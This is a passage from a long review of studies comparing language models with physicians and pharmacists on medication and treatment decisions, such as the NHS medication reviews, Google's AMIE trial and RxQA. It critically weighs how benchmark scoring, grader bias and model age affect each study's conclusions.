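| 1 | If the patient had a problem, did the model flag the patient? | 206 of 206 |
| 2 | If so, did it identify all the problems correctly? | 121 of 206 |
| 3 | If so, did it propose the right action? | 71 of 121 |

The other 71 patients had no problem that needed action, and the model correctly left 59 of them alone, a specificity of 83.1%. Its sensitivity was 100% because it flagged all 206 patients who did need action. It passed all three levels for 71 of those 206, or about a third. Adding the 59 patients it correctly left alone gives 130 of 277, or 46.9%.

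All-or-nothing marking makes this result look worse than it might otherwise. For all 85 patients where the model failed at level 2, it correctly identified at least one problem, and for 28 of them its only fault was to miss something. At level 3, the reviewer called 46 plans partly right and only four wrong. A pharmacist would probably find the model's advice helpful as a first draft, but anyone acting on it unchecked would have to worry about more than half of the patients.

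The perfect sensitivity, on the other hand, is probably too good. It is easier to agree with an answer on the screen than to notice what it has left out. To estimate this bias, Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient. Patients it had flagged the first time were flagged again in 96.4% of reruns, but patients it had cleared stayed clear in only 62.9%. From these rates they calculated how often a system this inconsistent could be expected to agree with an independent judge:

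(206 × 0.964 + 71 × 0.629) ÷ 277 = 87.8%

The reviewer had agreed with the model's flags for 95.7% of patients, so by this estimate bias raised the agreement rate by at least 7.9 percentage points. A reviewer who had not seen the model's answers would probably have rated it lower.

A single expert did the marking, so there is no way to tell how much of the 46.9% reflects that person's standards. The reviewer disagreed with a validated warning rule in 22 of the 73 patients who had triggered one, usually because something else about the patient mattered more.

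### How the reviews went wrong

Normand and colleagues found 178 separate failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five patterns.

| Pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when facts were missing | 51 | A 32-year-old woman on the combined contraceptive pill had a pregnancy on record from five months earlier. The model advised stopping the pill at once, without first checking whether she was still pregnant. |
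| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | A frail 80-year-old woman with heart and kidney disease had come off four heart medicines nine months before. The model recommended restarting all four. |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | A woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, to make up 3.75 mg. The model called this a duplicate and advised stopping the smaller tablet. |
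| Factual error | 25 | Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, an angina drug. In three reviews the model variously took it to contain clopidogrel, to be a calcium channel blocker and to be an opioid. |
| Right goal, unsafe route ("process blindness") | 23 | A 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment was taking amitriptyline, which can worsen confusion. The model was right to want her off it but advised stopping at once instead of tapering the dose. |

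The frail woman is the study's closest case to Tomás. For a patient with a poor outlook, stopping the four drugs is often a sensible part of end-of-life planning, even though good evidence supports each of them for someone with her heart disease and a guideline would recommend them. The model had her frailty score, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain its answer, which gives some support to Parsons's stronger claim.

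Other failures came from gaps in the record that a local clinician would have filled in automatically. The record of a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes showed no insulin prescription, and the model urgently recommended starting insulin. She must already have been getting it, because people with type 1 diabetes can't live without it. A hospital supplied it, and hospital prescriptions don't always appear in a family doctor's records.

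The prompt may explain some of the model's overconfidence, as Normand and colleagues acknowledge. They told the model to propose a specific action to resolve each problem and ruled out answers that only referred the patient to a specialist, because they wanted to avoid a system that always told people to seek medical advice. The reviewer then faulted the model for withholding methotrexate from a patient with a rheumatic disease, when the safer step was to speak to the specialist first.

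The same excuse does not apply to the ramipril mistake. The model flagged the combination of two strengths even though the same instructions included a warning that doctors often prescribe two strengths of a drug to reach a dose that no single tablet provides.

By this count, 153 failures were contextual and 25 were factual, a ratio of about 6 to 1. Normand and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how models apply their knowledge, and that looking up drug facts would fix only a minority of the errors. But the ratio depends on how the failures are classified. In one case, a 68-year-old man was taking 5 mg of apixaban twice a day, and the model advised a lower dose because his creatinine was raised. Raised creatinine is only one of the conditions for halving the dose, and a patient must meet two, as Mrs Hale does. Normand and colleagues classed this as applying a threshold too rigidly,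 but it could as easily be classed as a factual error about the rule. If 20 of the contextual failures were really factual, the ratio would fall to about 3 to 1.

### Harm, difficult patients and other models

A clinician also rated the harm each faulty recommendation would probably cause if someone followed it without checking. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of failures, mild harm from 43.5% and moderate harm from 7.5%. Moderate harm meant that the patient would need more treatment or suffer something permanent. One failure was potentially severe, and none seemed likely to be fatal. There was roughly one failure of at least moderate severity for every 20 patients reviewed.

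In the severe case, a 76-year-old woman with heart failure was taking verapamil, which is dangerous in that condition. The model flagged the danger and advised stopping the drug immediately. But she also had atrial fibrillation and was taking verapamil to control her heart rate. Normand and colleagues warn against being too reassured by the ratings, because changes to long-term medicines may carry less risk of severe harm than emergency prescribing does.

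Complicated patients got worse reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores also fell with age and with the number of long-term conditions. This fits the argument that models do worse when many considerations compete, though the three measures together explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. Chance seems to have played a large part, since over ten runs on the same record, a patient's best and worst scores differed by an average of 0.55 on an automated version of the scale.

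The clinician could not mark every model's answers, so Normand and colleagues tested other models with automated scoring, in which a second language model compared each answer with the clinician's verdicts. The original model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.459 at its medium reasoning setting. More reasoning lowered its score slightly, to 0.435, because it raised more false alarms. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.334. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.196, and MedGemma, a version with medical training, scored 0.239. Stating that a patient was White, Asian or Black did not change gpt-oss-120b's average score.

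These comparisons are biased towards gpt-oss-120b because the clinician gave verdicts in response to its answers. Normand and colleagues tested only open models that they could run inside the secure system that holds the records, though they describe these models as state of the art. They did not have the computing power there to test the largest ones. The study therefore can't show whether the stronger commercial models of 2026 would make the same mistakes.

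### Tests in single specialties

*Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025) tested four models by having them write complete drug plans for seven invented intensive care patients with problems such as sepsis and pneumonia. Seven critical care pharmacists reviewed every plan without knowing which model had written it. They reported a life-threatening recommendation in 57.1% of their reviews of Claude-2, 38.8% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for Llama-2 and 16.3% for GPT-4. They would have kept only 55% to 67% of the drugs in the plans.

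The test was in the autumn of 2023, and all four models are now many generations old. The count of 4.1 to 6.9 "medication errors" per plan also sounds worse than it was, because most were drug choices that the pharmacists thought they could improve on, for example by choosing a once-daily tablet over a twice-daily one. A typical pharmacist counted 29 errors in GPT-4's seven plans, only one of them an overt mistake.

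The pharmacists also disagreed about whether the plans were dangerous. For every GPT-3.5 plan, at least one of the seven saw a life-threatening recommendation, but on average fewer than three did. They might have disagreed about a colleague's plans too, but they were not given any to review.

Small mistakes also matter in kidney transplants, where drugs such as tacrolimus stop the body from rejecting the new organ. Slightly too much is toxic, and slightly too little risks rejection. Kudaş (2026), in *Can we trust chatbots for tacrolimus?*, put 150 questions to each of four models in November 2025. Two pharmacists and a physician marked the answers blind as correct and usable, safe but vague, or wrong.

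GPT-5.1 did best, with 91.3% of its answers correct and usable and two wrong. Gemini had the fewest usable answers, at 85.3%. GPT-4.1 and Claude each gave seven wrong answers, or 4.7%. The differences between the models could easily be due to chance. All four did better at explaining how a drug works than at dosing, where they tended to be vague. An answer might advise monitoring drug levels without mentioning whether they would rise or fall. Some wrong answers reversed the direction of an interaction, which could lead a doctor to raise a dose that should be lowered.

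There is some doubt about what Kudaş tested. The paper's limitations section describes GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 as "simulated next-generation models", although OpenAI had released both by the time of the test.

Quah and colleagues gave five models 259 oral surgery exam questions, and the models averaged 62.5% overall but only 45.9% on pharmacology, their worst subject. This result prompted Isleyen and Aydemir to test newer models on 36 drug questions in April 2026 (*Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, 2026). Claude 4.6 Sonnet averaged 14.75 out of 15 points per question, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.17 and ChatGPT 5.3 12.86.

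ChatGPT lost the most points on open questions, where it averaged 11.83, compared with 13.50 on multiple choice. The other two models showed no such drop, so this is weak evidence that models struggle to combine drug facts for a particular patient. The test was also rather small and easy, and scores so close to the maximum leave little room to find a weakness. Isleyen and Aydemir wrote the questions and marked the answers themselves. Still, the study gives little support to the claim that current models are bad at pharmacology.

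### Medication safety in simulated consultations

A written question usually supplies the facts that matter, but in a consultation the model has to find out what else the patient takes. *MedPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 366 simulated patients, each played by a language model with a made-up medical record. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, played the doctor in 7,097 text conversations, starting with only the patient's name and the reason for the visit.

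Other language models then graded the conversations on up to 105 points, each from 1 to 4. Three of the points cover whether the doctor spotted drug interactions, noticed conditions that rule a drug out, and recommended suitable monitoring. Fajardo and colleagues report that most models had significant deficiencies in medication safety and in recognising reasons to avoid a treatment. On recognising those reasons, MedGemma scored below 17% and Llama 3.3 no more than 10%. Even GPT-5 reached only 60% to 70% on the broader set of patient safety and care measures, which includes medication safety.

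In *MedPI*, models did at least as badly on diagnosis as on medicines, which complicates its use as evidence of a medication gap. Fajardo and colleagues describe differential diagnosis as the most notable weakness. The two Claude models scored 15% or less on whether their lists of possible diseases were complete and sensibly ranked. GPT-5 did about as well on core medical competence, which includes diagnosis, as on patient safety.

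The low diagnosis scores conflict with most other research, and may partly reflect the format, since a doctor chatting with a patient doesn't normally list every disease they're considering. Only 24 of the 366 patients had come for a diagnosis, compared with 90 who wanted advice about medicines. All the judges were versions of Gemini 2.5, and Fajardo and colleagues don't know how closely the judges' grades match those of medical experts. If the judges marked diagnosis too harshly, they may have done the same for medicines.

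### The missing physicians

None of these studies had physicians do the same work as the models. The NHS study, *MedPI* and the studies of intensive care plans, transplant questions and oral surgery questions all measured models against an expert's opinion, an answer key or a rubric. They show that models make mistakes with medicines, some of them dangerous, but they can't show that physicians make fewer.

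Physicians make many prescribing errors. Yang and colleagues cite a study at a children's hospital in which pharmacists found at least one prescribing error in 81% of discharge prescriptions. In the NHS study, Normand and colleagues used the patients who had triggered no warning rule to estimate that 41.5% of patients in the general population had a prescribing issue that needed action. Those patients were already under the care of doctors, so the estimate also suggests physician error. Some of the issues may have had a good explanation in notes that the reviewer couldn't see, but the same is true of some of the model's supposed mistakes.

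A few studies do compare models with people on medicines. *Comparative Analysis of Human and Large Language Model Performance in Pharmacology* (Rodriguez, Huet and colleagues, 2025) compared models with French students practising online for a pharmacy exam. Over 622 questions, scored with partial credit, the students averaged 0.594 out of 1, and the best model averaged 0.491 after extra training on similar questions. On the hardest fifth of the questions, the students led by only 0.352 to 0.336.

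However, the models were small. The best performer, a version of Mistral, had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and the largest had 70 billion. The University of Arizona Health Sciences reports a wider gap. On six exams in two pharmacy courses, ChatGPT averaged 53 and the students 82. Both results favour humans, but pharmacy students revising for a pharmacy exam are a poor stand-in for physicians, who might well score lower.

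Older and newer comparisons with working pharmacists give different results. In a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 did far worse than licensed pharmacists at prescription review. In a 2025 study, Yang and colleagues gave 27 hospital pharmacists an exam that included 51 single-choice questions. On those questions, the pharmacists' average accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 90.2% depending on rank, while xAI's Grok-4 scored 94.1%. Grok-4 beat the best rank by only two questions, and the pharmacists had to work without the references they would normally use. Still, if models lagged on medicines, we would expect them to score below specialists in the subject.

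The best support from a direct comparison with physicians comes from a study at a Boston clinic, which covered treatment plans as a whole rather than medicines alone. Evaluators rated the physicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective than those of Google's AMIE. This is close to what Parsons would predict, since a practical plan has to fit the patient's life and the local health service.

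Differences in method could also make models look worse at medicines than at diagnosis when they are not. The main studies of diagnosis used some of the strongest models of their time and gave credit if the right disease appeared anywhere on a list. The NHS study used a downloadable model and incomplete records, and gave full marks only if every problem and the proposed action were right. By that standard, a list of ten diagnoses with the correct one in fourth place would fail.

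## The case that the treatment gap has closed

Models usually do at least as well as clinicians on the same tests of treatment or medicines. Google has reported this in comparisons with primary care physicians, a mostly American university group has reported it with physicians working through management cases, and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has reported it with hospital pharmacists and junior doctors. People who think the gap has closed rely on these comparisons, and they also point out that many of the discouraging results come from models that their makers have since replaced.

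### Treatment plans over three visits

In June 2026 *Nature* published *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, in which Google tested whether AMIE, its diagnostic chatbot, could also look after patients once it had a diagnosis. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), explains how Google rebuilt the system.

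A chatbot has to answer within seconds, which is too little time to read a guideline. Palepu and colleagues therefore divided the work between two agents, both built on Google's Gemini models. The dialogue agent talks to the patient. Before each message it plans what to ask or explain, writes a draft and revises it. It also keeps notes on the patient, the likely diagnoses and the current plan, and these carry over to the next visit. The management agent works in the background and takes roughly 80 seconds to produce a treatment plan:

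1. It searches a library of 627 British clinical guidelines for those that fit the patient, and selects about six on average.
2. While the search runs, it drafts four plans from what it already knows.
3. It reads the selected guidelines in full, often 30 to 50 pages each, and merges the drafts into one plan of tests, treatments and follow-up, with references to the guidelines.

The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* includes AMIE's sample plan for an invented patient with headaches and an undiagnosed phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that usually grows in the adrenal gland. AMIE ordered the hormone tests that would reveal the tumour, suggested paracetamol for the headaches in the meantime and booked a follow-up visit within two weeks. It left out genetic testing, which doctors often recommend for these tumours, and didn't explicitly consider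 whether the patient's blood pressure was already an emergency.

The trial used 100 scenarios, 20 in each of five specialties, and 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India with a median of nine years' experience. Each scenario ran over three visits, with new symptoms, test results and responses to treatment. An actor went through all three visits by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician. The physicians could search the same guideline library as AMIE. Specialists then rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a physician had written them.

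On the first visit, the specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate overall, compared with 74% of the physicians'. The difference was no longer significant on later visits. In the 2025 figures, AMIE kept its lead throughout on two narrower measures.

| Share of treatment plans rated favourably | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise enough: AMIE | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| Precise enough: physicians | 67% | 70% | 70% |
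| In line with guidelines: AMIE | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| In line with guidelines: physicians | 75% | 76% | 81% |

Of the trial's measures, precision came closest to grading a prescription. A precise plan names the drug, the dose, how to take it and for how long, rather than just "prescribe an antibiotic." But a precise plan can still be wrong, and AMIE had a significant lead on the appropriateness of treatment at only one visit, the second (85% to 71%). The physicians may also have had less reason to specify a dose than they would with a real patient, because they were typing a plan for an actor and no pharmacist would fill it.

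The guideline scores also need to be interpreted with care. The physicians were not British, so they were probably unfamiliar with the British guidelines, which AMIE could read in a minute. Following a guideline is not always right, either. Palepu and colleagues note that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do, and in the NHS medication reviews, applying guidelines too rigidly was one of the model's most common faults.

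Specialists and actors also rated the consultations on ten features of management reasoning, such as weighing several defensible options and sharing decisions with the patient. In a typical comparison, AMIE and the physician tied in half the cases, AMIE was rated higher in 42%, and the physician was rated higher in 8%. Because ties were so common, it is more accurate to say that AMIE was at least as good as the physicians than that it was better.

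The paper uses the term "non-inferior", which in medical trials normally means that the researchers decided beforehand how much worse a result they would tolerate and then ruled out anything worse. The 2025 version describes only ordinary statistical tests for a difference. It also reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between 100% and 98% in appropriate follow-up. That can't be right, because a difference of two cases in 100 could easily occur by chance. A referee for *Nature* asked about it, and the group replied that it had found and resolved an inconsistency. For the final version, three specialists rated each case instead of one. The main conclusions survived, but the exact percentages may have shifted.

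The peer-review file that *Nature* published for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026) also raises doubts about the physicians. One referee, a doctor, read two complete scenarios. In the one about rheumatoid arthritis, the physician had jumped to a conclusion without asking further questions, which concerned both the referee and the colleagues who saw it. The physician in the other scenario behaved normally. The referee also tried AMIE and found it slow, with questions like those of a medical student. Two scenarios out of 100 are a small sample, but AMIE's lead would mean less if many of the physicians had put in little effort. Google's team later agreed to release all the scenarios, including 20 that it had used for development.

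### The RxQA questions

The same project tested knowledge of medicines separately with RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model on which Google had built AMIE's dialogue agent, wrote the first drafts. For a short question, it wrote a question based on a drug's label. For a long one, it first listed the drug's main problems, such as interactions or risks in pregnancy. It then wrote a question about an invented patient who had some of those problems, with four possible answers.

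The group took 100 short and 200 long questions from each country's drug reference. Eight pharmacists, four per country, reworded them where necessary and chose the correct answers without knowing the model's answers. They also rated each question's difficulty on a five-point scale from "trivial" to "impossible". The group counted the 282 trivial and easy questions as lower difficulty and the other 318 as higher difficulty.

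Three primary care physicians in each country supplied the human answers, first from memory (closed-book) and then with the relevant drug label (open-book). In the open-book test, AMIE had to find the label itself. Guessing would score 25%.

| Questions | Setting | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower difficulty | Closed-book | 52.8% | 46.5% |
| Lower difficulty | Open-book | 73.8% | 67.4% |
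| Higher difficulty | Closed-book | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| Higher difficulty | Open-book | 57.9% | 47.8% |

AMIE scored higher in every row, but only the differences on the harder questions were statistically significant. On the easier questions, having the label added about 21 points for both AMIE and physicians, which was more than the gap between them. Physicians with the label scored 67.4%, compared with 52.8% for AMIE without it. On the harder questions the label added only six or seven points, presumably because those questions required combining several facts.

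These scores are low for everyone. If the physicians guessed at random whenever they didn't know, their 41.5% means they knew the answers to only about 22% of the harder questions. That figure doesn't measure how safely they prescribe. Palepu and colleagues describe the human scores as a baseline for comparing AI systems, and note that in practice pharmacists advise on and check many medication decisions.

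A sample question shows how much the format differs from prescribing. A 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after a bee sting, with hives, swelling, dizziness and a blood pressure of 90/60. The question asks for the best initial dose and route of diphenhydramine, an antihistamine. But a doctor should give her adrenaline first, because her symptoms point to anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill within minutes. Since the question already names the drug, someone could answer it correctly without knowing that she needs adrenaline first.

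Cheng-Kuang Wu, another of the *Nature* referees, worried that Gemini might have written questions that suited Gemini. But the group had kept only questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash got wrong without the label and right with it, which should have made the closed-book test harder for AMIE. The pharmacists' revisions seem to have weakened this effect. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 48.1% without the label and 69.0% with it on the finished American questions. If the questions had not been revised and the model had answered consistently, it would have scored 0% and 100%. Models from other companies also did well, so a bias towards Gemini is unlikely to explain the main result.

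### Five management cases

AI's largest margin over physicians on treatment came from only five cases. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview written cases based on real patients, each followed by a series of questions about what to do next. Two physicians marked its answers against expert rubrics. Physicians' scores were available from an earlier trial of AI-assisted physicians that used the same cases.

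| Who answered | Median share of points |
|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 89% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 34% |

Each group of physicians had 46 members. After adjusting for differences between cases and between people, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that the model scored 48.4 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources (95% confidence interval 38.3 to 58.5) and 41.9 points higher than physicians with GPT-4. Gaps of that size on these cases are not plausibly due to chance.

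It is less certain that the gap would be as large on other cases. In the 2024 preprint, Brodeur and colleagues marked one answer per case, which gave a median of 86% and a wider interval of 31.7 to 66.3 points. For the journal they marked three answers per case, which measured o1-preview's performance on the five patients more precisely but did not add any patients. The physicians' scores also came from the earlier trial, so nobody marked the human and machine answers side by side without knowing which was which.

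Rubrics tend to reward long answers, but GPT-4 can also write at length, and it scored only 42%, compared with 89% for o1-preview. Unless o1-preview's answers were far longer, most of the difference must come from what the models recommended. However, the rubrics cover management as a whole, so the scores don't separately measure how good o1-preview's prescriptions were.

### Pharmacists and residents

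In December 2025, Yang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen Memorial Hospital in Guangdong and the Shanghai laboratory reported that the best models outscored 27 hospital pharmacists on 100 questions sampled from RxBench, their test of prescription review. The pharmacists came from three hospitals and held three ranks.

| Question type | Number | Pharmacists (range across ranks) | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
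| One correct answer | 51 | 83.3% to 90.2% | 94.1% (Grok-4) |
| Several correct answers | 10 | 20.0% to 23.3% | 80.0% (Qwen3-235B) |
| Short written answer | 39 | 0.245 to 0.322 out of 1 | 0.431 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The models' large lead on questions with several correct answers is based on only ten questions, and an answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no others. On a measure that gives partial credit, the pharmacists scored between 0.74 and 0.77 and the best models scored above 0.94. So the pharmacists usually picked most of the right options and missed or added one. They also had only two hours for 100 questions, a little over a minute each.

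The short-answer questions are the closest to a pharmacist's job. Each gives a patient's details and a prescription, and the person or model has to name the type of error, if there is one, and propose a remedy. The best model had a clear lead, though it scored poorly under the severe marking. GPT-4o scored 0.230, below even the most junior pharmacists, so testing only that model would have suggested that pharmacists were still ahead.

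Experience made little difference to the pharmacists' scores. The most senior rank did slightly better than the others on two of the three question types, and the most junior did slightly better than the middle rank on questions with several answers. Yang and colleagues suggest that senior pharmacists weigh risks more cautiously, which may make them hesitate over standardised questions. The test may also miss much of what pharmacists learn on the job, since its cases came from training textbooks.

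Another experiment in the same paper also suggests this. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a middling model, on 2,547 more questions from such textbooks. Its short-answer score rose by nearly 30%, which put it ahead of every general-purpose model. It may have become better at reviewing prescriptions or learned how the textbooks classify errors, which would have helped a lot because an answer with the wrong category scored zero.

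The Shanghai laboratory also built SafeMed-R1, a Chinese medical model based on the same Qwen3-32B, and four of RxBench's authors worked on it. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) compared the model with five junior clinicians in their first or second year after medical school. The researchers wrote 30 vignettes in the style of hospital records, each with at least one medication hazard, such as a toxic drug level or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. Two senior clinicians and a clinical pharmacist rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

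The raters scored the model and the junior clinicians similarly on medical correctness, and chance could explain the gap between the averages of 4.73 and 4.53. For medication safety, consistency with guidelines and clinical usefulness, they gave the model a median of 5 and the junior clinicians a median of 4. The model did better on these measures in more than 70% of the vignettes.

Every vignette contained a hazard, so the test couldn't penalise false alarms. A model that warns about something in every prescription would do well on all 30 vignettes but would give needless warnings on a ward, where many prescriptions are fine. Doctors one or two years out of medical school are also too inexperienced to represent physicians in general, although they write many hospital prescriptions.

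Ding and colleagues' exam results offer some evidence that the gap has not closed. They ran 12 models and versions on Chinese licensing-style exams for different professions, and 11 scored lower on the pharmacist's exam than on the physician's. SafeMed-R1 scored 67.6% on the pharmacist's exam and 81.0% on the physician's. Almost every model showed a gap of 11 to 17 points, which would be expected if models were weaker on medicines. But the pharmacist's exam may also be harder, and there is no way to tell without scores from people who sat both.

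### Old models and new ones

Medical studies take a long time to run and publish, and companies release new models every few months. GPT-4o was already over a year old when Henry and colleagues tested its knowledge of tablet strengths, and the models whose intensive care plans alarmed pharmacists dated from 2023 or earlier. The successful results also came from older models. *Science* published o1-preview's results about 19 months after the model's release, and the AMIE trial that *Nature* published in June 2026 used a Gemini model from 2024.

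The argument that an old model's failure is poor evidence about a current one requires evidence that newer models are better at this kind of work. Brodeur and colleagues provide some. On their five cases, GPT-4 scored 42% and o1-preview, released about 18 months later, scored 89%. OpenAI has reported a similar rise on HealthBench, which scores models' responses to health conversations against physicians' rubrics. GPT-4o scored 32.0%, o1 41.8%, o3 59.8% and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode 67.2%. HealthBench covers health questions of all kinds, so the rise may not be the same for medicines.

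Google's team later ran newer models on RxQA at the referees' request, so the test directly checks how those models handle questions about medicines. Because licensing rules prevented the team from testing other companies' models on the British questions, the fullest comparison uses the 300 American ones.

| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 48.3% | 61.3% |
| AMIE as first tested | 59.0% | 72.0% |
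| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1% | 74.7% |
| o3 | 70.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.7% | 76.3% |

GPT-5 scored about ten points higher from memory than the physicians did with the drug label in front of them. The last three models all beat the original AMIE without any components built specifically for medicine. Wu concluded in his review that most of the improvement came from progress in the underlying models, and that AMIE's added components helped the newest ones little. When the team rebuilt AMIE on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 76.3% open-book, the same as GPT-5.

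A third referee pointed to similar results for whole consultations. Google's team had rerun its trial as a simulation, with AI systems playing the patients and marking the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model without AMIE's additions, substantially outperformed AMIE built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. This is weaker evidence than the specialists' ratings, because AI graders can score particular models higher for their style.

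The RxQA results also suggest a limit to the argument. When given the drug label, systems from Google and OpenAI all scored between about 75% and 77%. Some of the remaining questions may have disputable answers, in which case no model could score much higher. If not, the newest models in this comparison share a weakness in applying drug information they have been given. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, but pharmacists could find out by reviewing the questions that every model got wrong.

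OpenAI launched HealthBench Professional, a more recent benchmark, in April 2026 together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free tool for medical work, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system tested with the benchmark, reports that OpenAI selected 525 conversations from 15,079 between clinicians and a chatbot. The conversations came from 50 countries and 26 specialties. A model writes the next reply, and graders score it against a rubric that physicians wrote for that case. *InclusionMed* (2026), which includes the benchmark in a wider set of tests, uses a length-adjusted score because long answers can influence automated grading.

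iatroX's *HealthBench Professional and the New Race to Benchmark Clinical AI Properly* reports that GPT-5.4, working inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 59.0 out of 100, higher than physicians who had unlimited time and full access to the web. The physicians therefore didn't have to work from memory, which is the usual complaint about such comparisons. But OpenAI made both the test and the winning product, and the overall score combines advice on patients with paperwork and medical research. The lead could come from writing better referral letters, so the score is only indirect evidence about prescribing.

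There seems to be no published study comparing clinicians on medicines with a model released in the second half of 2026. The trend suggests that such a model would do better than the ones above. That is a reasonable expectation but not a result, and treating it as one would let anyone dismiss any failure by saying that the next model will fix it. The claim that the gap has closed therefore rests on models from 2024 and 2025 for medicines, and on somewhat newer ones for clinical work in general.

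### Facts that come with the question

Sceptics reply that the relevant facts are supplied in these tests but not in real prescribing. RxQA did this deliberately, instructing Gemini to include in the long questions everything that a highly experienced pharmacist would need to pick the correct answer. The SafeMed-R1 vignettes also listed the patient's current medicines and essential test results, with a few distractors.

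A test question about Mrs Hale, the 82-year-old with atrial fibrillation, would give her age, weight, creatinine and nine medicines in a single paragraph, and would probably mention the ibuprofen she takes for her knees. Her physician might find a record with a weight from three years ago, two drugs she has stopped taking, and no ibuprofen, because she buys it herself. The dose of apixaban is easy to work out once someone has found all this. In the NHS reviews, the model got everything right for fewer than half the patients when it had to work from real but incomplete records.

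This objection applies less to the AMIE trial, because both AMIE and the physicians had to question the actors, and some scripts had the actors be less than truthful. But Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios had definite answers and, unlike real cases, required little searching through old notes. The follow-up visits dealt only with the patient's main complaint and took place a day or two apart, whereas in practice they might be weeks apart.

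The reply doesn't support the claim that physicians are better at choosing treatments. On these tests, physicians had the same facts as the models, or the same chance to ask for them, and still did no better. If physicians have an advantage, it must be largely in finding the facts or noticing that one is missing, and most of these tests barely measure those skills.

PhysicianBench, a newer benchmark that *InclusionMed* also uses, does test the search. An AI agent receives an instruction about a patient and has to find the information in a simulated health record, take the necessary actions and document them. The benchmark has 100 cases with 670 checkpoints in total, and the agent passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. *MDIA* lists PhysicianBench among the tests on which even leading models struggle. Physicians might also struggle if they had to pass every checkpoint, so a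 low score for the models would show a gap only if physicians were tested on the same records.

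## The case that these tests say little about clinical skill

Some of the people who warn against reading too much into the diagnosis studies also ran them. Peter Brodeur and Adam Rodman, two of the researchers behind the *Science* paper, helped to lead *The State of Clinical AI*, the January 2026 review that Handler describes. In it they and their colleagues argue that impressive results often depend on how narrowly a study frames the problem. (Their own 2024 preprint had "superhuman" in its title, but the journal version does not.)

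Sceptics of this kind accept the scores but doubt that a written case tests what physicians do when some facts are missing, others are irrelevant and nobody has narrowed down the question. Exams can't resolve this doubt, because recent models answer nearly every question correctly. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam. Several groups have therefore designed tests on which a model that only recognises familiar cases should do badly.

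### Naming every possible disease

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a reference work for clinicians. The oldest models dated from 2024, and the newest included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each case unfolded in stages, with the model asked to write a differential diagnosis, choose tests, give a final diagnosis and decide on treatment. A model that failed one stage still received the information for the next. Rao and colleagues ran every case three times and collected 16,254 answers.

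According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But they failed to give a fully correct differential diagnosis in over 80% of attempts. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, a 2023 study of similar cases by some of the same researchers, also found that ChatGPT did best on final diagnoses and worst on initial differentials.

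After accounting for differences between questions, Rao and colleagues estimated that the models were about 13 percentage points more accurate on management than on differential diagnosis. Parsons would presumably have expected the opposite. But the management questions had an answer key, so they required little weighing of preferences, which he thinks models do badly.

The 80% figure depends largely on how the answers were marked. An answer counted as correct only if it included every disease in the key and no others. Suppose the key for Mrs Hale listed the five conditions that her physician considered. A model that named all five and added asthma would fail, just like a model that named none.

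Peter Attia's *clinical performance of ai models* reports that accuracy on the differentials was around 75% with partial credit. The two figures are compatible. If a question had six options and a model judged each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right only 18% of the time (0.75⁶) and fail the other 82%. A final diagnosis usually has one right answer, so there are fewer chances to make a mistake.

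The scoring also explains an apparent conflict with Brodeur's results. On the journal cases, o1-preview got credit if the correct disease appeared anywhere on its list, with no penalty for extra diseases. Most of those lists would probably have failed by Rao's standard.

No physicians took Rao's test, so the idea that clinicians patiently refine their lists of possible diagnoses is an assumption. In Boston, o1 was least accurate at triage, when the record contained the least information, but both physicians' scores were lower than o1's at that stage. Early diagnosis could therefore be the stage where models perform worst but still outperform physicians by the most.

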